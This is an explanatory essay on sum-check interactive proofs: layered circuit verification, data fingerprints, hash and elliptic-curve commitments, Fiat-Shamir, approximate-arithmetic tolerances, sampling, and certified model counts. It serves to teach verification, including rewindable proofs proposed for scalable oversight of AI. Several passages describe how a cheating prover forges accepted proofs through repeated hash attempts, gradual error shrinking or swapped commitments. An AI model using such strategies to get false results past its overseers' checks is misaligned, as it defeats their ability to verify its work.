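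On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, both with Lean versions. Earlier results had ruled out small circuits for the permanent only if the circuits had a fixed number of layers. Anthropic's paper runs to about 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and names Claude as its only author. According to *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, a report from the Belarusian site kv.by, the paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. The paper makes the same claim, over every field, for a polynomial that sums over the round trips through a network. This second polynomial is needed for fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the determinant's minus signs make no difference and the permanent is as easy to compute as the determinant.

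Root.cz (2026) reports that three independently written checking programs have confirmed Anthropic's Lean proof. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that "No human mathematician has checked the proof". Lean checks the statements in its own files, so a reader still has to confirm that these match those in the paper.

If the proofs are right, no refinement of tables, diagrams or elimination can compute every expected cost of this kind in a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. The proofs don't establish how far above polynomial the number must be, and the expected cost may still be easy to compute for a given cost model. They also apply only to calculations that treat numbers as indivisible. A program that examines individual bits and branches on them might do better, which is one reason the result doesn't settle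 whether P equals NP.

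## How does the verifier finish when the cost model is large, and can others recheck the result?

At the end of every run of sum-check, the verifier must calculate the value of g at a random point, because it can't simply take this value from the prover. For the delivery, this takes two brackets and a multiplication. For a longer formula, the verifier substitutes the random numbers for the variables and works through the brackets, so the time grows in proportion to the formula's length. A formula with ten thousand occurrences of variables needs some tens of thousands of additions and multiplications, which a phone finishes in milliseconds. A Bayesian network with small tables is just as easy, because the verifier uses every table entry once. The last step is harder when the cost comes from a long program or a large table of data, and it is impossible when nobody can write the cost down, for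 example because it is a human judgement.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

If every gate of a long program has its own variable, the last evaluation is still quick, but a program with a million gates needs about a million rounds. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol in 2008 that needs far fewer rounds. It works on circuits arranged in layers, in which each gate reads only from the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. The two parties replace it with a claim about the next layer down, and repeat this until they reach the inputs, which the verifier knows.

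Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, starts with two simpler methods that fail. If the verifier asks for both inputs of every gate, the number of values to check doubles with each layer. If it follows only one input, chosen at random, it has only a 1 in 2^d chance of catching a prover who lies about a single gate d layers down. Polynomials solve the problem, as they do in the check by halves.

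In the delivery example, the verifier had to compute g(10, 3, 7), which is 86 modulo 101. Suppose the prover computes it instead, using a small circuit. The lower gates compute a = x1 OR x2 and b = x2 OR x3, and the upper gate multiplies a by b.

1. The prover states that a = −17 and b = −11. The verifier multiplies them and gets 187, or 86 modulo 101, as claimed.
2. The verifier merges the two values into one claim. The straight line with the value −17 at 0 and −11 at 1 is 6t − 17. The verifier picks a random t, say 5, and gets 13. If the prover had lied about a or b, the false line would meet the true one at no more than one of the 101 possible values of t.
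3. At t = 5, the line through a and b has the value −4a + 5b, so the prover now has to show that −4a + 5b = 13.

The last claim is a sum over pairs of inputs:

13 = Σ w(u, v) · (u + v − uv), where u and v run over all the inputs.

The weight w is −4 for the pair (x1, x2), which feeds gate a. It is 5 for the pair (x2, x3), which feeds gate b, and 0 for all other pairs. The sum is −4 × (−17) + 5 × (−11) = 68 − 55 = 13, as it should be. If each input has a two-bit label, a pair has four bits, so sum-check verifies the sum in four rounds.

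Those rounds turn the two labels into two random points, and the verifier needs the value of the inputs' polynomial at both. Here the verifier can compute both values alone. In a deeper circuit, the values come from another layer of gates, so the prover states them and the verifier merges the two claims as in step 2. The prover sends that layer's polynomial restricted to the straight line through the two points. The verifier checks it against the stated values and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim per layer. Jin calls this the "2-to-1 trick" and notes that it was already common in other kinds of proof.

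Suppose a circuit has 100 layers of about a million gates (2^20) each. Each gate's label has 20 bits, so a layer takes 40 rounds with three coefficients each, and the polynomial along the line has another 21 coefficients. The prover sends 14,100 numbers in total, or about 226 kilobytes, for a circuit of 100 million gates. With the prime 2^127 − 1, the soundness error is below one in 10^34.

In general, the prover's running time is polynomial in the number of gates. The verifier's is the length of the input times a polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of gates. This bound holds only if the verifier can evaluate the polynomial for the weights w, which describe the wiring, at a random point without reading the whole circuit. It can do so if the wiring follows a simple rule. Otherwise it has to read the wiring in advance, which is worthwhile only if the same circuit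 is used many times.

For an expected cost, running the cost program on random numbers, as above, again leads to degrees that can double with every layer. The parties can instead treat all the scenarios as one very wide circuit, with a copy of the program for each scenario and zeros and ones as inputs. With 30 risks and a program of 100 layers of 10,000 gates each, the first 30 rounds reduce the expected cost to a claim about the programs' outputs at one random point. Each layer then takes 58 rounds, 30 for the scenario and 14 for each of the two gate labels. The total is 5,830 rounds instead of about a million, though the prover still has to run the program a billion times.

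Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, designed a version for many copies of one computation, in which the verifier has to process the wiring of only one copy. For circuits with regular wiring, he also reduced the prover's running time to be proportional to the number of gates, S. A straightforward prover needs time proportional to at least S³, and earlier work had reduced this to S log S. In his tests on multiplying matrices and counting the distinct items in a data stream, the prover took less than ten times as long as an ordinary program that only computes the answer. The prover running on a graphics processor was faster than the ordinary program running on a conventional processor.

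Current systems prove much larger batches. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) timed the proof system Flock on the basic step of BLAKE3, a hash function. Flock's prover took 19.8 seconds on one processor core for about a million runs of that step.

### A table that the verifier reads once

Many averages run over a list of data instead of all combinations of risks. Suppose a planner has a file of 2^20 (about a million) scenarios, each with a probability and a cost. If each row has a 20-bit label, the expected cost is a sum over 20 yes-or-no variables, and the exchange takes 20 rounds. The summed polynomial is the product of the two columns' multilinear extensions, so it has degree 2 in each variable. The prover therefore sends three numbers per round, or 60 in total, which take up just under a kilobyte. The prover folds the columns in half after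 each challenge, so it needs only about five million multiplications, which take a fraction of a second.

For the last check, the verifier needs the value of each column's multilinear extension at the random point. This value is a weighted sum of all the column's entries. A row's weight is the product of one factor for each bit of its label. If r is the challenge for a bit, the factor is r when the bit is 1 and 1 − r when it is 0. In the delivery's table, the five failing rows have the following weights at the point (10, 3, 7).

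| Failing scenario | Weight |
|---|---|
| bridge | (−9) × 3 × (−6) = 162 |
| bridge, driver | (−9) × 3 × 7 = −189 |
| storm, driver | 10 × (−2) × 7 = −140 |
| storm, bridge | 10 × 3 × (−6) = −180 |
| all three | 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 |

They add up to −137, or 65 modulo 101. (The value is not 86, because g has degree 2 in x2 and so is a different polynomial.)

The verifier can calculate this number before the exchange. It only needs to pick the random point in secret, read the table one row at a time, and keep a running total for each column. The point and the totals together serve as a fingerprint of the data. For the planner's file, the fingerprint is 20 coordinates and two totals, or 352 bytes, and the verifier can then delete the file. The point must stay secret until the rounds reveal it one coordinate at a time, because a prover who knows the challenges can get any total accepted. Each fingerprint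 therefore works only once. A verifier who expects to ask 100 questions can prepare 100 fingerprints in the same pass, which takes 35 kilobytes.

A verifier who wants only a single total and is reading the file anyway could add up the million products directly, with about a twentieth of the arithmetic that a fingerprint takes. The fingerprint is useful when the verifier doesn't know the question yet. Thaler's example is a business that processes billions of transactions a day and stores them with a cloud provider. It can take the fingerprints while uploading the data and ask months later for, say, the average loss on deliveries over 5,000 euros. The prover handles the comparison with 5,000 by the layered protocol, which also ends with the value of the data's polynomial at one random point. Thaler notes that all his protocols work with a verifier of this kind, which follows from an observation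 by Cormode, Thaler and Yi about earlier interactive proofs.

The accuracy of an AI model on a test set is an average too. Each test item counts as 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if wrong. Even if the verifier holds the test items, a prover saves it the work of running the model on each one. Once the parties have agreed on how to round the model's arithmetic, they can express the model as a circuit. The wide circuit contains one copy of this circuit for each test item.

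Guan and colleagues measured a related task, in which a circuit computes whether most of a small image classifier's answers are a given digit. The answers were computed in advance. With 67 million answers, the largest size tested, the prover took 0.9 seconds, about 60 times as long as a direct count. The verifier took 1.9 milliseconds and the direct count took 16, but below about seven million answers the direct count was faster. The verifier's advantage would be much larger if each answer required a fresh run of a large model.

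### Fixing a table that the verifier never sees

Sometimes the verifier can't read the table because it is too large or because its owner keeps it secret, as companies often do with their model weights. The prover must then commit to the table before the first challenge. Otherwise, the prover could wait to see the random point and then invent a table whose value there makes the final check pass.

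One kind of commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Nobody can find two files that produce the same string. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left. To reveal one of a million entries later, the prover shows it along with the 20 hashes needed to recompute the final string from it, which total 640 bytes.

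The verifier, however, needs a weighted sum of all the entries. If the prover arranges the million entries in a square of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, each entry's weight is its row's weight times its column's weight. The prover multiplies each row by its weight, adds the rows together and sends the verifier the 1,024 sums. The verifier multiplies each sum by its column's weight and adds the results.

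To make it hard to cheat on those 1,024 numbers, the prover lengthens every row with an error-correcting code and commits to the lengthened rows. After coding, rows that differed in a single entry differ in a large share of their positions. The verifier lengthens the 1,024 numbers in the same way, asks for some random columns, and tests whether the weighted sum of each column gives the matching number. The verifier also uses another random combination of the rows to check that the prover applied the code properly. Guan and colleagues use a layout of this kind and read 64 columns, which keeps the error of this step below 2^−42. For the square, 64 columns hold 65,536 numbers, or about a megabyte, compared with 17 megabytes for the whole table.

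Other commitments are much shorter and use elliptic curves, which are sets of points that can be added together. Computing k·G from a whole number k and a point G is easy. Finding k from G and k·G is the discrete logarithm problem, which has been far too hard to solve for well-chosen curves. To commit to two numbers m1 and m2, the prover publishes the point m1·G1 + m2·G2, where G1 and G2 are public. If the prover finds a k such that G2 = k·G1, the commitment no longer binds them to m1 and m2, because m1 + k and m2 − 1 give the same point.

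A commitment of either kind fixes a table but does not show that the table is the right one, so a prover can commit to probabilities that favor the plan. Someone else has to confirm that the commitment matches the agreed data, for instance a statistics office that publishes the top hash along with its figures.

If the prover is a computer program that runs on the verifier's own machine, no commitment is necessary. The verifier can save the program's state as soon as the program has chosen a table, and restore that state before each question. Each run then receives only one question, so the program can't adapt its answers to one another. Guan and colleagues call this a rewindable interactive proof. They rebuilt Flock this way and cut the time for the million BLAKE3 steps from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. The method fails if the program can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

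### Turning the exchange into a file

A record of an ordinary sum-check exchange convinces only the person who drew the challenges. Anyone who knows the challenges in advance can write a record that passes the verifier's checks for a false total, so an outsider can't tell whether the prover and verifier made up the record together.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the interaction. The prover computes each challenge by hashing the cost model, the claimed total and all the polynomials so far. It can then run the whole exchange alone and publish the total with the round polynomials. Anyone can recompute the hashes and carry out the verifier's tests. The published file is no longer than the prover's messages in the interactive version. The method suits sum-check and the layered protocol because the verifier in both sends only random numbers. A secret fingerprint no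 longer works, because the prover knows all the challenges, so large tables need a commitment instead, which the hash must also cover.

Hashed challenges let a dishonest prover make repeated attempts to cheat. In the interactive version, a prover who falsely claims that six scenarios fail has a 1 in 101 chance of surviving the first round. With hashed challenges, the prover can choose among 101 polynomials whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and all but one of them agree with the true polynomial at one point. The prover can compute the hash for each and publish a polynomial only if its challenge is the point where it agrees with the true one. The chance that at least one of them works is about 63%.

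Making this search impractical takes a larger prime than an interactive exchange requires. With a 61-bit prime and degree 3, a cheating prover needs on average about 8 × 10^17 attempts, which would take a thousand machines nine days if each tried a billion hashes a second. With the prime 2^127 − 1, even 2^80 attempts would have only about a 2 in 10^14 chance of success. Guan and colleagues give the threat of repeated attempts as a reason why Flock's standard setting makes a cheating prover do about 2^128 units of work in each round. In their own interactive version, an error of 2^−40 is enough, because a cheating prover gets one attempt and the verifier sees it fail.

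The security of the file therefore depends on more than the proof that sum-check is sound. That proof covers provers with unlimited computing power, but the file is convincing only if the prover lacked the computing power for enough attempts. The file's security also assumes that the hash values behave like random numbers that nobody can steer, and that the programmers left nothing out of the hash. Programmers have left things out in published systems. If they leave out the cost table, for example, a prover can work out the challenges first and then adjust the table's entries until the last check succeeds.

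No one has proved that a real hash function is random enough for every protocol. In 2025, cryptographers showed that in some standard uses of the method, a cheating prover who designs the circuit can get a false statement accepted. The attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function itself, so the countermeasure is to choose a hash function that takes more layers to compute than the circuit has. It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the cost model.

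### The elliptic-curve claims of late 2026

Short commitments depend on the discrete logarithm problem, and several groups now claim to solve it faster. At the end of October 2026, researchers in Bochum published an algorithm that builds on the new counting methods from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, gives its running time for a curve over a b-bit prime field as 2^(C · b / (log b)^(1/4)), for some constant C. On P-256, a widely used curve with b = 256, the best earlier methods take about 2^128 steps. If C were 1, the new bound would be about 2^152, which is worse. The Bochum paper doesn't give a concrete number of steps for P-256.

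On 24 November, a group at Zhejiang University added an algorithm that makes no random choices. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, 菅野 (Satoru Kanno) applied its steps to P-256 and found that one step alone takes far more work than the known attacks. He saw no reason to change the estimate of 2^128, though he didn't rule out that a different way of counting could be faster.

Two days after he posted this, the US National Security Agency advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to also withstand quantum computers. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency didn't say which systems. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from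 the advisory's wording that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* takes a similar view. Mozilla hasn't seen the details, but its engineers assume that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. Where post-quantum methods aren't available, Firefox will prefer the larger curve P-384 to P-256. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports a joint statement by three US agencies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In early December, nobody had publicly recovered a secret key, and independent experts had not yet confirmed the counting results behind the published algorithms. It isn't known whether the undisclosed discoveries are related to those algorithms.

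The doubt is reason enough for a new proof system to avoid commitments on 256-bit curves. A prover who can compute discrete logarithms can swap the committed table after seeing the challenges and still produce a file that passes every test. Hash-based commitments, fingerprints and sum-check itself don't depend on discrete logarithms. Existing proofs are less exposed than encrypted messages, which an adversary can store now and read once an attack is ready. To prove a false total, the prover needs the attack when making the file, so a file that is certain to predate the attack can still be trusted.

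## Can the protocol handle rounded numbers and approximate totals?

Planners usually compute costs and probabilities in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in the most common format) and rounds the result of every operation. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can affect the answer. If we start with 10^16, adding 1 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting 10^16 and then adding 1 gives 1. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) point out that programmers usually can't control the order in which a graphics processor carries out parallel operations, so the same program can produce different totals on the same machine.

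Sum-check can't tolerate rounding errors, because closeness between numbers has no meaning in a finite field. Modulo 101, for example, 1/3 is 34 but 0.33 is 68. An honest prover whose total is wrong only in the last digit is therefore defending a false claim, as a dishonest prover would be.

### Fixed-point numbers

The usual remedy is fixed-point encoding, in which the parties multiply every number by an agreed power of 10 or 2, round it to a whole number, and calculate exactly from then on. Writing the delivery's probabilities in tenths was a simple case of this.

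However, exact multiplication makes numbers longer. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation*, by Chen, Cheon and colleagues, gives the example 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, where the product has twice as many decimals as its factors. This matters little in a plain expected cost, where each term is a single product and a randomly drawn prime keeps the numbers short. But neural networks and long simulations keep multiplying results by other results. Squaring a number with two decimals 20 times in a row gives an exact answer with about two million decimals.

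Such a program has to round as it goes, and the prover must prove that every rounding was correct. Rounding is awkward to express with additions and multiplications. A circuit can work on individual bits and drop the lowest ones, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers then takes 256 "and" gates, plus the gates that add up their outputs, instead of a single gate. Chen and colleagues instead replace the prime modulus with a prime power p^e, so that every number has e digits in base p. A polynomial of degree less than ep then sets the lowest digit to zero. They tested this on 128 × 128 matrices, with multiplications nested 12 deep and 16 binary places. Their prover took three minutes per matrix multiplication, compared with two and a half hours for the original layered protocol.

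With fixed-point encoding, an accepted proof establishes the exact result of a rounded model, but not how far that result is from the intended one. For independent risks, changing one probability by some amount changes the expected loss by at most that amount times the largest possible loss. If we round 100 probabilities to whole percentages, each can be off by half a percentage point, so the expected loss on a 10,000-euro delivery could be off by as much as 5,000 euros. Rounding to six decimals reduces this to 50 cents. Bounding the error is much harder for a long program, because someone has to work out how the rounding errors build up from step to step.

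### Checks with a tolerance

At the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026, Bitan and colleagues presented a version of sum-check that works directly with real or complex numbers. The prover sends the same round polynomials as before, but with rounded coefficients. The verifier no longer demands equality and accepts small differences, up to a tolerance δ that shrinks as the exchange goes on:

| Check | Largest difference allowed |
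|---|---|
| s1(0) + s1(1) against the claimed total H | δ |
| sk(0) + sk(1) against the previous claim, in round k | δ / 2^(k−1) |
| sn(rn) against g(r1, …, rn) | δ / 2^n |

The tolerance halves in each round because the remaining sum has half as many terms, and so about half as much rounding error. The challenges come from a finite set S of equally spaced points. For real numbers, the points lie in an interval, such as 0 to 1. For complex numbers, they lie on the circle of radius 1 around zero.

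Suppose the prover and verifier count the delivery's failing scenarios this way, with real numbers and δ = 0.01. An honest prover might send 1.001X + 1.999 instead of the exact X + 2. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.999, which is close enough to 5. A liar who claims 6 can again send 2X + 2. After the challenge r, the new claim is off by r. The next check allows a difference of 0.005, so the liar can answer honestly from then on if the challenge is at most 0.005, whereas in the finite field this would work only if the challenge were 0.

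A larger set of challenges barely helps, since about half a percent of equally spaced points always lie below 0.005. A proof of soundness therefore needs to bound how often a polynomial can be small, rather than just count its roots. A higher degree limit allows small values at more points. If the limit is 2, a liar whose total is off by 1 can send a polynomial that differs from the true one by X², which is below 0.005 at 7% of the points. With degree 3, the difference can be X³, which is below 0.005 at 17% of them.

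A theorem published by Evgeny Remez in 1936 limits how much of an interval a polynomial can be small on. If a polynomial of degree d reaches size M somewhere in an interval, its size is at most m on no more than a fraction 4 · (m/M)^(1/d) of that interval. Bitan and colleagues use a sharper form of this inequality and a similar 2020 result for the complex circle.

### How many extra digits the proof needs

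Their main theorem has two parts. Let ε be the largest error in a single addition, subtraction or multiplication. If δ is at least some constant times d · 2^n · ε, the verifier always accepts an honest prover whose total is accurate to within δ. If the claimed total is off by more than Δ, the verifier accepts with probability at most

nd/|S| + 2^n · ((n + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c).

The first term is the same as in the finite field, except that the number of possible challenges replaces the field size. The second term comes from the tolerance and falls gradually as the error in the false claim grows relative to δ. The number c depends on the degree. For complex numbers it is about 1.66 for degree 1 and 3.97 for degree 2, and for real numbers it is about 2.52 and 5.86. The theorem gives no guarantee for totals that are off by more than δ but less than Δ, so the verifier may reject a total that is nearly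 right.

To bring the soundness error down to 1/2, we can choose 4nd possible challenges, which makes the first term 1/4. The second term is also at most 1/4 if Δ/δ is at least (n + 1) · 2^(c(n+2)). The logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits by which the checks must be finer than the guarantee:

| Variables | Degree | Bits between Δ and δ, complex | Bits between Δ and δ, real | Bits between δ and ε |
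|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 41 | 60 | 20 + a constant |
| 20 | 2 | 92 | 134 | 21 + a constant |
| 100 | 1 | 177 | 264 | 100 + a constant |
| 100 | 2 | 412 | 604 | 101 + a constant |

The middle columns follow from the proved formula. The last column follows from the condition on δ, which the paper gives only up to a constant factor, so the exact number of bits depends on how the parties carry out the arithmetic.

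An expected cost usually has degree at least 2, because the probabilities and the cost each contribute 1. With 100 risks and complex numbers, the parties then need at least 513 bits below Δ. If the verifier wants the total to the nearest euro, they must calculate to more than 150 decimal places. Ordinary floating-point numbers have 53 significant bits, so software would have to combine several to represent one number.

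Using complex numbers requires fewer extra bits, but the values can be larger. At x = y = −1, the bracket x + y − xy equals −3, so a product of 99 such brackets can reach 3^99 in absolute value, which takes 157 bits before the point. When x and y are real numbers between 0 and 1, every bracket also stays between 0 and 1. For a long formula, the real version may therefore need only slightly more bits in total than the complex one.

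For an ordinary expected cost, the finite field is still the better choice. The whole-number version with 100 risks works with a randomly drawn 61-bit prime, and its soundness error is far below 1/2. Bitan and colleagues concede that their precision requirement is no better asymptotically than that of methods using a large random prime. They expect the prover to save work by using a processor's built-in floating-point instructions instead of translating the computation into finite-field arithmetic.

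Even with the tolerance, the prover can't estimate the total by sampling. With 20 variables of degree 2, an honest prover's total must be about 5 × 10^27 times as accurate as the guarantee the verifier gets. Methods that let a weaker prover give an approximate count work differently.

### How a large error can shrink

Over a finite field, a false claim either becomes true or stays false in each round, and the size of the error doesn't matter. If the verifier's checks allow a tolerance, the prover can reduce the error a little in every round.

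Suppose the prover works with real numbers and in each round sends the true polynomial plus the current error times X². The added term is 0 at X = 0 and equals the current error at X = 1, so the sum check passes exactly. The challenge r then multiplies the error by r². If the challenges are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20 rounds typically shrink the error by a factor of about 10^17, but the tolerance by a factor of only about a million. So about half the time, the verifier accepts a total that is off by 10^11 times δ. The verifier loses about 37 bits to this strategy alone, so no better proof could reduce the 134 bits in the table to less than 37.

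Analyzing each round separately and adding up the results, as in the finite field, would require about 273 bits here. Bitan and colleagues get a better result by tracking the error through all the rounds together, because a prover who needs 20 lucky challenges in a row will rarely get them.

The gradual shrinking of the error is a bigger problem in the non-interactive version, where the prover computes the challenges with a hash function and can retry each round. With 20 variables of degree 2, complex numbers, and 247 bits between Δ and δ, a false total passes the interactive version with probability below one in a trillion, provided there are enough possible challenges. A prover who can retry needs to shrink the error by only 12 or 13 bits per round. Each attempt succeeds with probability about 1 in 72, so the whole forgery takes around 1,400 hashes.

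Bitan and colleagues prove that the chance of a successful attempt in any one round is at most

d/|S| + 2 · (δ/Δ)^(1/(nd))

for complex numbers, with 8 in place of 2 for real numbers. They also describe a cheating strategy that comes within a small constant factor of the complex bound, so a better proof can't improve it much. To force a cheating prover to make about 2^128 attempts, the parties need roughly 5,200 bits between Δ and δ for 20 variables of degree 2, and 26,000 bits for 100 variables. Bitan and colleagues conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would give the same security without the extra digits. Earlier work by other researchers proves this only for protocols in which the error per round exceeds the overall soundness error by as much as possible.

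### From single sums to whole circuits

Bitan and colleagues work out an application to a sum of products. Someone owns two lists of about a billion (2^30) numbers each, stored at two different hospitals, and wants to show that the lists are essentially uncorrelated. The claim is that the products of matching entries add up to roughly zero. The exchange takes 30 rounds, and at the end each hospital evaluates the multilinear extension of its own list at one random point, without having to send its data to the other. The expected cost over the planner's file of scenarios is also a sum of products.

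For this case, a short script shows that 111 bits between Δ and δ are enough for a soundness error of 1/2, while the general formula requires 132. With 227 bits and enough possible challenges, the error falls below one in a billion. The script only evaluates the error bounds. Bitan and colleagues haven't built a prover or a verifier, and they leave measuring running times to future work. They also leave open how to commit to a table of approximate numbers.

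Their paper also leaves the layered protocol for circuits as an open problem. Checking a neural network or a long simulation would require this protocol. The problem is hard because a polynomial in many variables can be tiny almost everywhere but large in a few places, so Remez's theorem has no useful counterpart.

Das, Gupta and colleagues proposed a solution in a November 2026 preprint, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. The layered protocol merges two claims about a layer, each at a different point, into one claim at a random point on the line through both. The error bounds hold only on the complex unit circle, and most of that line lies off it, so Das and colleagues leave both points where they are. If the prover has claimed the values a and b, the verifier picks a random number λ on the circle and continues with the claim about a + λb. Errors in a and b can cancel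 for only a few values of λ, and the prover must commit to both values before learning λ. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output is very likely to still be detectable at the end.

The number of extra bits of precision in their proof grows in proportion to the number of layers, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each, the protocol has about 6,000 sum-check rounds, and the proof has to allow for the error shrinking by about 33 bits in each. That adds up to about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, for every number exchanged. The bound shows that this much precision is enough, but the protocol may need much less.

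## When is sampling or a written certificate the better check?

Sum-check needs a prover who can compute exact sums over all scenarios, and for many cost models nobody can compute them. Without such a prover, the verifier can estimate the total by sampling or accept an approximate count. Where an exact count is possible, a written certificate is an alternative to sum-check. Anyone can recheck the certificate, and the check uses no randomness.

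| Method | Verifier's work | Prover's work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | compute the cost of thousands of scenarios | none | total within a fixed share of the cost range, with high probability |
| Sum-check | check short messages and evaluate one polynomial once | compute exact sums over all scenarios | exact total, with a tiny soundness error |
| Written certificate | read a file that may take gigabytes | compile the formula and prove the result equivalent | exact total, with no soundness error |
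| Random hashing | check individual scenarios, and sometimes proofs that there are no others | find scenarios that meet extra random conditions | total within a chosen factor, with high probability |

### Sampling

To estimate an expected cost, the verifier draws scenarios according to their probabilities, computes the cost of each and takes the average. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far such an average can stray. If every cost lies between 0 and R and the verifier draws m independent scenarios, the average misses the expected cost by tR or more with probability at most

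2 · e^(−2mt²).

For an error of at most 1% of the range with 99% confidence, t is 0.01 and m must be at least ln(200) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500. In the delivery example, that many samples give the expected loss to within 100 euros, so they would very probably reveal a false claim of 2,500 euros when the true value is 2,240.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of risks, so 26,500 scenarios are enough for three risks or ten thousand. Sampling also doesn't require turning the cost model into a polynomial or avoiding rounding, and the costs can even come from a human judge. But the verifier must draw the scenarios, because a prover who supplied them could leave out the failures.

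Precision is expensive. An error of 0.1% of the range takes 2.65 million scenarios, a hundred times as many as an error of 1%.

Sampling can also compare many plans at once. Suppose the verifier tests 2^20 plans on the same scenarios and wants every average to be off by at most 1% of the range. Each plan adds another chance of a misleading average, but m grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, so m = 96,000 scenarios are enough. The plan with the lowest average then costs at most 2% of the range more than the cheapest plan. This takes about 10^11 cost calculations and needs no prover.

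### A rare, very large loss

Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion euros, which adds 1,000 euros to its expected cost. A sample of 26,500 scenarios has only about a 2.6% chance of including the loss, so most samples miss it. A sample that includes it once overstates its contribution by a factor of almost 38. Hoeffding's bound still holds, but an error of 1% of the range is now 10 million euros.

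To find the average to within 100 euros with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires about 2.6 × 10^14 scenarios. Bernstein's inequality requires fewer, about 1.1 billion, because it takes the variance into account and the cost here is almost always zero. At one second per simulation, that is still 35 years of computing. The verifier also needs to know the variance, but a sample that misses the loss gives an estimate of zero.

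A verifier who knows which event causes the loss can use importance sampling. The verifier draws the event half the time instead of once in a million, and multiplies each recorded loss by two millionths to compensate. Every draw then counts as either 0 or 2,000 euros, and about 1,060 draws are enough for the same precision. This doesn't help if the loss comes from a combination of facts that nobody has thought of.

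Sum-check counts such a combination exactly, because the total covers every scenario, including those nobody has noticed. But if the cost model assigns no loss to a disaster, the protocol will confirm a total that leaves that loss out.

### Written certificates of exact counts

Many formulas have a certificate of their count that a computer can handle, though no one expects every formula to have a short one. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for such certificates called CPOG.

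A program first compiles the formula into a graph of "and" and "or" operations that obeys two rules. The parts joined by "and" must have no variables in common, and the parts joined by "or" must never be true together. The delivery formula, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), breaks both rules. An equivalent formula that obeys them is

x2, or (not x2 and x1 and x3).

If the risks are independent, their probabilities now multiply at every "and" and add at every "or", which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.224. Even a graph with millions of operations takes only one pass. If the probabilities change, the verifier can reuse the same certified graph but would have to run sum-check again.

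The certificate must prove that the graph and the formula are equivalent, which takes two steps:

1. **Whenever the graph is true, the formula is true.** The part x2 satisfies both brackets. The other part contains x1, which satisfies the first bracket, and x3, which satisfies the second.
2. **Whenever the formula is true, the graph is true.** Suppose the formula is true but the graph is false. Then x2 must be false, so the brackets force x1 and x3 to be true. But this makes the second part of the graph true, which is a contradiction.

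For a large formula, the second step can take millions of lines. Each line lists the earlier lines it depends on, so the checker can follow forced values without searching. The verifier doesn't need to trust the program that compiled the formula or the one that wrote the certificate.

Certificates for counts need stricter rules than certificates that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier system could be made to accept a wrong compilation. With three variables, the formula "x1 or x3" has six satisfying assignments. Adding the bracket "x2 or not x3" reduces the count to four, but the earlier system allowed this because this kind of step never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

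Bryant and colleagues tested their programs on 180 formulas from the 2022 model counting competitions. The compiler D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and 111 of these passed a full check. Writing and checking the certificate and computing the count typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula, and some files exceeded 150 gigabytes. For seven more formulas, only the first step of the proof succeeded. That step proves that every assignment that satisfies the graph also satisfies the formula, so it still establishes a minimum for the count.

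The 111 checks used a fast C checker that nobody had formally verified. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) found that it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The error was in the arithmetic that computes the count from the graph, and a one-line change fixed it. A slower checker, which Bryant and colleagues had verified in Lean, made no such mistakes, but its proof relied on two unproved lemmas, a gap that Fichte and Szeider have since closed.

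Their own program, count-catcher, turns certificates into Lean theorems. It succeeded for 96 of the same 180 formulas, or 104 with more time, and the largest certificate took 33.9 gigabytes. The median time in Lean was 16 seconds. The checks themselves take about a quarter as long as with the older verified checker, partly because the file omits the first step of the proof, which the checker can compute from the graph.

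The largest example in *count-catcher* is the number of Latin squares of order 8. These are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column, and there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. The proof combines 737 certificates totaling 7.9 terabytes, and Lean took 90 hours to check them. A direct formula has 512 variables, each appearing in 24 brackets. A sum-check exchange for that formula would take only about 200 kilobytes, but a prover would have to compute all the round polynomials.

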